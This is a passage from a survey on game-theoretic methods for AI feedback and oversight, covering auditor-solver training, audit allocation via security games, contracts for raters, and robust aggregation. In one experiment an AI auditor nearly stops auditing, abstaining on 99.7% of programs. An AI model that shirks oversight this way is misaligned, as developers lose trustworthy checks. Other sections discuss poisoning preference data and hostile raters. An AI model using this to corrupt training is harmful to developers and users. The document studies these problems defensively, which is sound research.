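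On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive version scored lower on the principal's overall value than the original model, the fixed-binary version and the solver trained alone. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to its frequent abstentions, which they think suited its training mix of problems better than the new one. This can't be the whole explanation, because under the principal's scoring, abstaining on a problem the solver would get wrong lowers the total only if the auditor would catch the error more than about 73% of the time. Nearly all the withheld answers would have been wrong, so either the auditors caught most errors on this test or the adaptively trained auditor caught a smaller share than the others.

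The scoring is open to question because a solver that is always wrong, paired with an auditor that always notices, would score 0.5, more than the 0.21 that the final pair in the adaptive run scored on the held-out problems. A developer who would rather be told "I don't know" than receive a wrong program with a warning would need different scoring values.

### Did the auditor keep auditing?

Under the fixed-default rewards, the auditor had almost stopped auditing by the 46th of 80 rounds, when it was abstaining on 99.7% of the programs it saw. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as the tension their theory describes, where the solver's improvement removes the auditor's reason to inspect.

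The reward values may be another cause. About 60% of the solver's answers on the held-out problems were still wrong at the end, so there were plenty of errors to find. But good tests are hard to write, and this profile penalized failed attempts heavily. The auditor scored 1 for a catch, −1 for a false alarm, −2 for an invalid test and −0.15 for a valid test that missed an existing bug. Abstaining on a buggy program scored 0. An auditor that often made mistakes would therefore score best by abstaining, even if most programs had bugs.

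The fixed-binary auditor stayed active throughout. It earned a reward of 1 for each catch and faced no penalties, so a fixed reward can be enough to keep an auditor working. However, the solver in the fixed-binary version did not abstain at the right times.

The adaptive version improved the solver more than the auditor. The researchers measured the two improvements separately by pairing solvers and auditors from different stages of the run and scoring each pair by the principal's values.

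| | Auditor before training | Auditor after training |
|---|---|---|
| Solver before training | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Solver after training | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Training the auditor improved the score considerably with the original solver, but by only 0.03 or 0.04 with the trained solver. The best score, 0.29, came from pairing the final solver with an auditor from round 22. The experiment is therefore better evidence that changing rewards can teach a solver to abstain than that it can keep an auditor auditing.

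### How much did the adaptation matter?

The controller showed little sign of having discovered which rewards work best. It used all eight profiles about equally, between 8 and 11 times each. Its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, while the random noise it added to each estimate had a standard deviation of more than 0.3, so its choices by the end were close to random.

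The eight profiles also differ from the baselines in how they reward a solver that is unsure of its answer. The table shows the solver's rewards in some of them. A correct program always gets a reward of 1. The last column gives the chance of success above which attempting a problem has a higher expected reward than abstaining, if the auditor never catches anything.

| Rewards | Abstain | Wrong but missed | Wrong and caught | Chance needed |
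|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed binary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed default | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0% |
| High reward for abstaining | 0.55 | 0.1 | −1 | 50% |
| Extra penalty for missed errors | 0.1 | −0.55 | −1 | 42% |
| Average of all eight profiles | 0.17 | 0.01 | −1.03 | 16% |

The fixed-binary solver never had a reason to abstain, and the fixed-default solver lost its reason when its auditor stopped inspecting. Several of the eight profiles reward caution whatever the auditor does, so the adaptive version may have done better just because it spent time using them. A controller that picked profiles at random might have done as well, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report that comparison. A fixed reward equal to the average across the eight profiles would also be a useful baseline, although it might make the solver abstain almost always, as the fixed reward of 0.1 did in the solver-only run.

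The penalty for missed errors also requires a full set of tests, and a developer who has those tests doesn't need an auditor to find out whether a program works. For a research plan or a long summary, the developer would learn about a missed error only through something like random review, so the method remains untested on the work where auditing matters most.

### Where to spend scarce audits

In the games described so far, every answer is equally worth inspecting. In *Stackelberg security games*, the defender also has to decide where to look. Airport police and the US Coast Guard have used these games to plan patrols, and *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) suggests using them to allocate audits of AI systems.

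A security game has a set of targets and a defender who can't protect them all. The defender commits to a random pattern of coverage, and the attacker learns the probabilities and picks one target. Each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker picks and whether the defender is covering it. Covering the attacked target never makes the defender worse off or the attacker better off.

For example, suppose a developer can recheck one of two batches of raters' comparisons. An attacker gains 3 by poisoning batch A unnoticed, because those comparisons influence the policy strongly, and 1 by poisoning batch B. A recheck reduces the gain to 0. If the developer always checks A, the attacker poisons B and gains 1. If the developer picks a batch by tossing a coin, the attacker poisons A and gains 1.5 on average. The best plan is to check A 75% of the time and B 25%, which limits the attacker's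 average gain to 0.75 whichever batch they poison.

Suppose that an attacker who is caught also loses 2. Checking A 60% of the time and B a third of the time is then enough to make both attacks unprofitable, and leaves the developer some spare capacity. As with the committed inspector, a heavier penalty reduces the number of checks needed. But a penalty works only on attackers with something to lose, such as raters who could lose their jobs, and would hardly deter someone with a supply of disposable accounts.

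Kim and colleagues propose three uses of these games. The first is to check preference data for poisoning, which they consider urgent because earlier work shifted models' outputs by corrupting 1% to 5% of the comparisons. The defender could recheck influential comparisons or suspicious raters more often, but at random, so that an attacker who learned part of the policy couldn't easily avoid the checks. The second is to divide reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law before a model's release. The third is to decide which of several models should handle each task, since the cheaper ones may fail more often.

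Only the general definition of a security game is formal here, and the applications to AI are proposals without their own theorems or experiments. The defender would need to know how much harm each poisoned comparison could do, and Kim and colleagues list estimating this as an open problem, along with collusion between raters and data that change over time. The standard game also assumes that the attacker strikes a single target, which fits poisoning badly. Someone who poisons feedback can alter many comparisons at once, each too minor to be worth checking, and the effects on the policy add up.

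## Where do the two formulations agree, and where do they conflict?

Principal-agent formulations assume that the other party has its own objective, while adversarial formulations mostly assume that this objective is for the developer to fail.

| | Principal-agent family | Adversarial family |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic player | A rater, policy or auditor | A rival policy, an attacker, a critic or a corrupter of labels |
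| Its goal | More pay or reward for less effort, or a policy it likes | To beat the trained system or do it as much harm as possible |
| What is hidden | Effort or true preferences | Which attack or error will come |
| Who commits first | The developer, who sets the pay, the reward or the rule for combining reports | Often nobody; in some versions one of the models |
| Solution concept | Best response to a contract, or honesty as the best strategy | Minimax policy or Nash equilibrium |
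| Robustness claimed against | Anyone with the assumed motive | Any opponent the game allows, whatever the motive |
| Good feedback | Careful, honest reports | Comparisons that still point the right way under attack |

### When the order of moves makes no difference

In a zero-sum game, who commits first matters less than it seems to. In the earlier example, a developer can recheck only one of two batches of comparisons. An attacker gains 3 by poisoning batch A unnoticed and 1 by poisoning batch B unnoticed. If the developer commits to checking A 75% of the time, the attacker's average gain is at most 0.75.

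Now let the attacker commit first, to poisoning A 25% of the time and B 75%. If the developer checks A, the attacker succeeds only with B and gains 0.75 × 1 on average. If the developer checks B, the attacker gains 0.25 × 3. Both are 0.75, so neither side gains or loses by going first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many options:

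$$\max_{p}\min_{q} J(p,q) \;=\; \min_{q}\max_{p} J(p,q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities with which the players choose their options. As Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, the best strategies to commit to in these games are also the Nash equilibrium strategies.

The result holds only if the second player learns the first player's probabilities but not its actual choice. If the developer had to reveal which batch it would check, it would check A, and the attacker would poison B and gain 1. If the attacker had to reveal its choice first, it would gain 0. Likewise, the Nash and Stackelberg versions of the preference game differ because the Stackelberg follower sees the leader's actual answer.

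A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, and its policy gives each one a probability. The minimax theorem therefore applies to the preference game, even with a KL penalty on each player. In theory, a developer gets the same answer whether they describe zero-sum safety training as a defender committing to a policy or as two models moving at once. But a neural network can't represent every policy, and training may stop short of the optimum, so the order of updates can still matter.

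### When commitment pays

The order of moves can matter a lot in games that aren't zero-sum. Conitzer gives a small example whose payoffs fit a company that can check a rater's work. The first number in each cell is the company's payoff and the second is the rater's.

| | Careless rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Check | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The company's payoff is 2 higher when the rater is careful than when the rater is careless, and checking lowers its payoff by 1 whatever the rater does. If both sides move at once, the company therefore never checks. The rater is then careless, and each side gets a payoff of 1.

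A company that commits to checking everything makes the rater careful and gets a payoff of 2. It does better by committing to check 51% of the time. The rater still prefers to be careful, by 0.51 to 0.49, and the company gets 2.49. Its payoff approaches 2.5 as the checking rate falls toward 50%. A promise to check would not work unless it were binding, because the company would want to skip the check once the rater had done the work. The rater also mustn't know which items the company will check, which is why golden questions should look like the others.

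von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show that a leader who can commit to probabilities gets payoffs at least as high as in the Nash equilibria of the same game. A company can also commit to payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who commit to both. In one of their games the leader gets 0 in the ordinary equilibrium and can't do better by committing only to actions or only to payments, but gets 1/3 by committing to both. A company that decides both how often to check and how much to pay is in a similar position, except that their leader can base payments on what the follower did. In a principal-agent problem the company sees only noisy signs of effort.

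Commitment can also make solutions easier to compute. There are efficient algorithms for finding the best strategy to commit to in a two-player game, but none is known for finding a Nash equilibrium when the game isn't zero-sum. This advantage disappears when a leader pays several followers who also react to one another, unless the leader can also send them signals that coordinate their choices. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that without such signals, finding the best payments is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

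### Should a developer raise the penalty?

Suppose a careless rater who gets caught loses 2 instead of getting 0. A company that can't commit still never checks, so the penalty changes nothing. A company that can commit needs to check only slightly more than a quarter of the time, and its payoff rises from almost 2.5 to almost 2.75.

Agarwal and colleagues start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. A heavier penalty deters more if the chance of being caught is fixed, but in their own model the auditor responds to a heavier penalty by inspecting less.

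Most adversarial training defines the attacker's payoff as the developer's loss, so the developer has no penalty to raise and can only remove the attacker's opportunities.

### A contract for an agent with unknown options

The two families come closest in Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015). The principal knows some of the actions the agent could take but suspects there are others. The agent wants the most pay for the least effort, as in any principal-agent problem. But the principal judges each contract by its worst result over everything the agent might be able to do, which is a minimax criterion.

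Carroll proves that the best contract is linear, meaning that it pays the agent a fixed share of the output. Suppose the share is one third, and the agent knows a way of working that would bring in 400 after the cost of effort. Any other method the agent prefers must also bring in at least 400. The principal keeps twice what the agent is paid, so the principal gets at least 800. In general, if the share is $\alpha$ and the agent can get at least $V_A$ from the known methods, the principal is sure of

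$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,V_A.$$

To prove that no contract guarantees the principal more than a pure share of output, Carroll starts with any contract, drawn as a curve of pay against output. Carroll then finds a straight line that never falls below the curve and touches the region under consideration at the principal's worst case. If the principal offers the line as the contract instead, every output pays at least as much as before, so the agent's minimum payoff can't fall. The line also ties the principal's payoff to the agent's at least as well as the old contract did, so the principal's guarantee is no worse. Removing any fixed payment from the line saves the principal money and leaves a contract that pays the agent only a share of output.

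For example, suppose a rater can produce labels worth $100 with effort that costs the rater $25. The best share to pay the rater is $\sqrt{25/100}$, or 50%. The rater then nets $25 by the known method, and the company keeps $50. The rater would switch to a shortcut that takes no effort only if it produced at least $50 of value, so the company still keeps at least $25.

A share of 26% looks better for the company, which would keep $74 if the rater used the known method. But the rater would clear only $1, so they would prefer an effortless shortcut that produced slightly more than $4 of value, and the company would keep about $3. A pass/fail bonus can fail in the same way. If the company pays $50 for any output worth at least $60, the rater will prefer an effortless shortcut that reaches $60 slightly more than half the time, which leaves the company about $5 on average.

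The guarantee has limits that matter for feedback. Carroll assumes that pay can't go below zero, which is realistic for raters. He also assumes that the principal can observe the output it cares about, but a company that pays by golden questions sees only the answers to a sample of easy questions. Most importantly, although the contract is robust to methods the principal doesn't know about, it isn't robust to an agent who might gain a great deal from a bad action for reasons other than pay. Carroll's example is an agent who can steal all the output, and another would be a rater who badly wants the LLM to favour one political party.

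The result doesn't transfer directly to the reward for a policy either, because a reward costs the developer nothing, so there is no reason to keep the share small. The reason for linearity still applies, though. A threshold reward works well if the developer knows exactly how the policy will respond, but a reward proportional to true value is safer if the policy may respond in ways nobody thought of, provided the developer can measure that value.

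Carroll also shows that the order of moves matters when the principal has to offer a single contract, because the principal could guarantee more by choosing it after learning what the agent can do. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lets the principal draw the contract at random, which improves the guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large amount. Every contract the principal might draw is still linear. The paper proves this by finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum game between the principal and an imaginary opponent who chooses the agent's options. With random contracts the order of moves stops mattering, as it did with the two batches of comparisons. Randomizing helps only if the agent's options don't depend on which contract is drawn.

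### Lazy raters and hostile raters

Suppose 90% of raters are careful and prefer response A to response B 55% of the time. The other 10% are bad raters. If they flip coins, the share of votes for A is

$$0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 54.5\%.$$

If they always vote against A, it is

$$0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0 = 49.5\%,$$

and B wins.

If lazy raters flip coins, the majority stays on the right side however many of them there are, but the company needs about 23% more labels in this case to be equally sure of the result. If enough raters are hostile to reverse the majority, more labels make the company more confident in the wrong answer. The hostile share needed to reverse a majority of size $p$ is $1 - 1/(2p)$, which is 9.1% when $p$ is 55%, 31.5% when it is 73%, and 47.4% when it is 95%.

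Paying raters can address laziness. Liu and colleagues attribute poor labels to causes such as exhaustion and lack of expertise, and don't assume bad intentions. A rater who flips a coin fails half of the golden questions, so a bonus for passing them gives that rater a reason to read before voting. If the bonus works, the share of votes for A returns to 55%. No method of combining the labels can restore that share, because coin flips contain no information to recover. The bonus doesn't stop a hostile rater, who can answer the golden questions correctly, collect the money and still vote against A.

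Robust aggregation can handle the hostile raters, but it needs each rater's votes, not just the total. Suppose 100 raters each judge 200 comparisons of the same kind. The 90 honest raters each pick the A-type response about 55% of the time, and the ten hostile ones never pick it. The average rate across all 100 raters is 49.5%, but the median is slightly under 55%, which correctly puts the A-type response ahead.

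This works because each honest rater is uncertain. If 55% of the honest raters always prefer A and the other 45% always prefer B, the hostile raters look exactly like honest ones who prefer B. The median rater then prefers B, and no other method can find the right answer from the votes alone. Any defence therefore has to assume something about how honest raters disagree.

### A known motive or the worst case

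If the company knows that the hostile 10% always vote against A, it can correct for them and infer from the 49.5% that 49.5/90, or 55%, of honest raters prefer A. If they might vote either way, the honest rate could be anything from 44% to 55%, and the company can't tell which response people prefer. Knowing the motive therefore lets the company reach an answer that a worst-case analysis can't. But guessing the motive wrong can lead to the wrong answer. If only 45% of honest raters choose A and the hostile 10% vote for it, A gets 50.5% of the total vote, and the company's correction puts the honest rate at 56%.

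Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) study this choice for image classifiers in *Adversaries With Incentives*. Ordinary adversarial training prepares a classifier for an opponent who gains from any mistake. Their method instead lets the developer specify an *incentive uncertainty set*, a list of what the opponent might want, and trains the classifier against the most harmful opponent whose motive is on the list. This is the same as ordinary adversarial training if the list contains every possible motive, and the same as training without an opponent if the list is empty.

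One experiment used photographs of animals and vehicles. The opponent gained only by making the classifier confuse the two groups, for example by getting it to label a dog as a truck. The table shows the accuracy of one type of neural network.

| Training | No attack | Opponent with that motive | Opponent who gains from any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an opponent | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
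| Against that motive | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Against the worst case | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Knowing the motive added about 5 points without an attack and 6 points against the expected opponent. Being wrong about it lost 12 points. The gain was smaller when the opponent wanted mistakes within a group, such as calling a dog a cat. A worst-case attacker tends to cause these mistakes anyway, so knowing the motive rules out little. Ehrenberg and colleagues leave text to future work, and the size of these effects may be quite different for language models.

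The $1/k$ limit on strategyproof training is a similar price for assuming too little about what raters want.

Even when the players' motives are known, a game can have several equilibria. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the followers settle on the one that is best for the leader. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the leader is a principal who decides how often to audit each kind of report and collects penalties from agents caught lying. These could be raters who falsely claim medical training to get better-paid work. The agents act in their own interests, but among the possible equilibria they choose the worst for the principal.

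This pessimism would count against peer prediction, because a company would have to plan for the equilibrium in which nobody reads.

### What does disagreement mean?

A rater who disagrees with the majority may be careless, may have different values, or may find the two options about equally good. The table shows three ways to get a 55% majority for A and, for each, how often a rater would give the same answer if asked twice.

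| Behind the 55% | Same answer twice | Effect of paying for more care |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads carefully but finds it a close call | 50.5% | None |
| Raters split 60–40 with firm views, but half their answers are random | 62.5% | The majority grows to 60% |
| Raters split 55–45 with firm views and read carefully | 100% | None |

A repeat check clearly identifies the third case, but it can't distinguish the first from pure carelessness, because undecided raters contradict themselves about as often as raters who answer at random.

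Preference cycles are another possibility, which only shows up across several comparisons. If raters judge three equally good responses at random, the three majorities have eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles, so noise alone produces an apparent cycle a quarter of the time. More labels help distinguish real cycles from false ones, because the margins shrink towards zero only in a false cycle.

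The two formulations tend to lead to opposite mistakes when raters disagree. A company that treats every disagreement as low effort may dismiss raters with unusual values, and a reward model trained on the remaining raters' feedback will underrate responses that the dismissed raters would have liked. A preference game takes the reported preferences as given, so its equilibrium policy may partly fit noise.

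### Several meanings of feedback quality

Both families need some idea of what a good label is. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

- *Extension*: raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for.
- *Evidence*: raters help the designers find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks.
- *Authority*: raters decide, as representatives of the public, how the model should behave.

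The same 55% vote means something different under each of these roles. Under extension, the designers can overrule it whenever they disagree. If the question is factual and each rater is independently right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 raters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is almost always right. If the question is what the community thinks, the answer is the 55% itself, and recording only that A won discards the information the developer wanted. Under authority, how the vote should count depends on what is fair. Majority rule is a natural starting point, but a minority that loses every vote has a legitimate complaint.

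The right checks on raters also depend on their role. Golden questions written by the designers suit extension. Agreement between raters is a reasonable sign of quality under extension or on factual questions, where there is one answer to converge on. Neither check suits raters who are meant to represent a varied public. For these raters, Coyne recommends random or representative selection and warns against removing people for disagreeing.

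The two formulations also differ on what counts as honest feedback. A rater who sincerely prefers blunt answers, and says so, gives the designers what they need if they want to know what the public likes, but fails at the task if they wanted raters to apply a policy of politeness. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that their raters represent the population whose preferences matter. Without that assumption, a strategyproof method would accurately collect the views of people who may not represent that population.

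Coyne finds all three roles in published work. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their model to their own preferences as researchers, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In work from the same year, Anthropic researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. Some projects combine the roles in conflicting ways. For example, a company that describes its raters as representatives of the public but drops those who disagree with its staff makes its own decisions look like the public's.

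Coyne proposes collecting feedback separately for different kinds of questions. Style can follow the designers' taste, while checking the accuracy of a drug dose requires evidence from people who know the subject. Whether a word is offensive depends on community standards. For political controversies, Coyne prefers giving a representative group real authority. Collecting feedback this way costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each kind counts when they conflict. Coyne also suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree, since each has to guess which role to play. That is plausible, and a company could test it by giving different raters different instructions.

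### The best case for each family

Contracts work best with professional raters on questions that experts can settle, such as drug doses. Most of these raters want to be paid and keep their jobs, so the assumed motive is roughly right. The company can write golden questions, fix the rate of checks in advance and observe the results over many weeks. Better pay also produces new information, since a rater who would otherwise have guessed now reads the answer.

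The case for adversarial methods is strongest when the developer doesn't know who will use the model. Anyone can send a prompt to a public chatbot, and one person who finds a way to get harmful answers can share it with others. The developer can't offer these users a contract and doesn't know what they want, but it can list many of the things they are able to do and use a model to generate attacks of those kinds with little effort.

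For raters, the two approaches can support each other. Suppose careful raters would prefer A 60% of the time, but half the labels are random, so the measured rate is 55%. Hostile raters can reverse the result if they make up 9.1% of the total. If better pay makes all the other raters careful, the rate rises to 60% and the hostile share has to reach 16.7%, even though the hostile raters still vote the same way.
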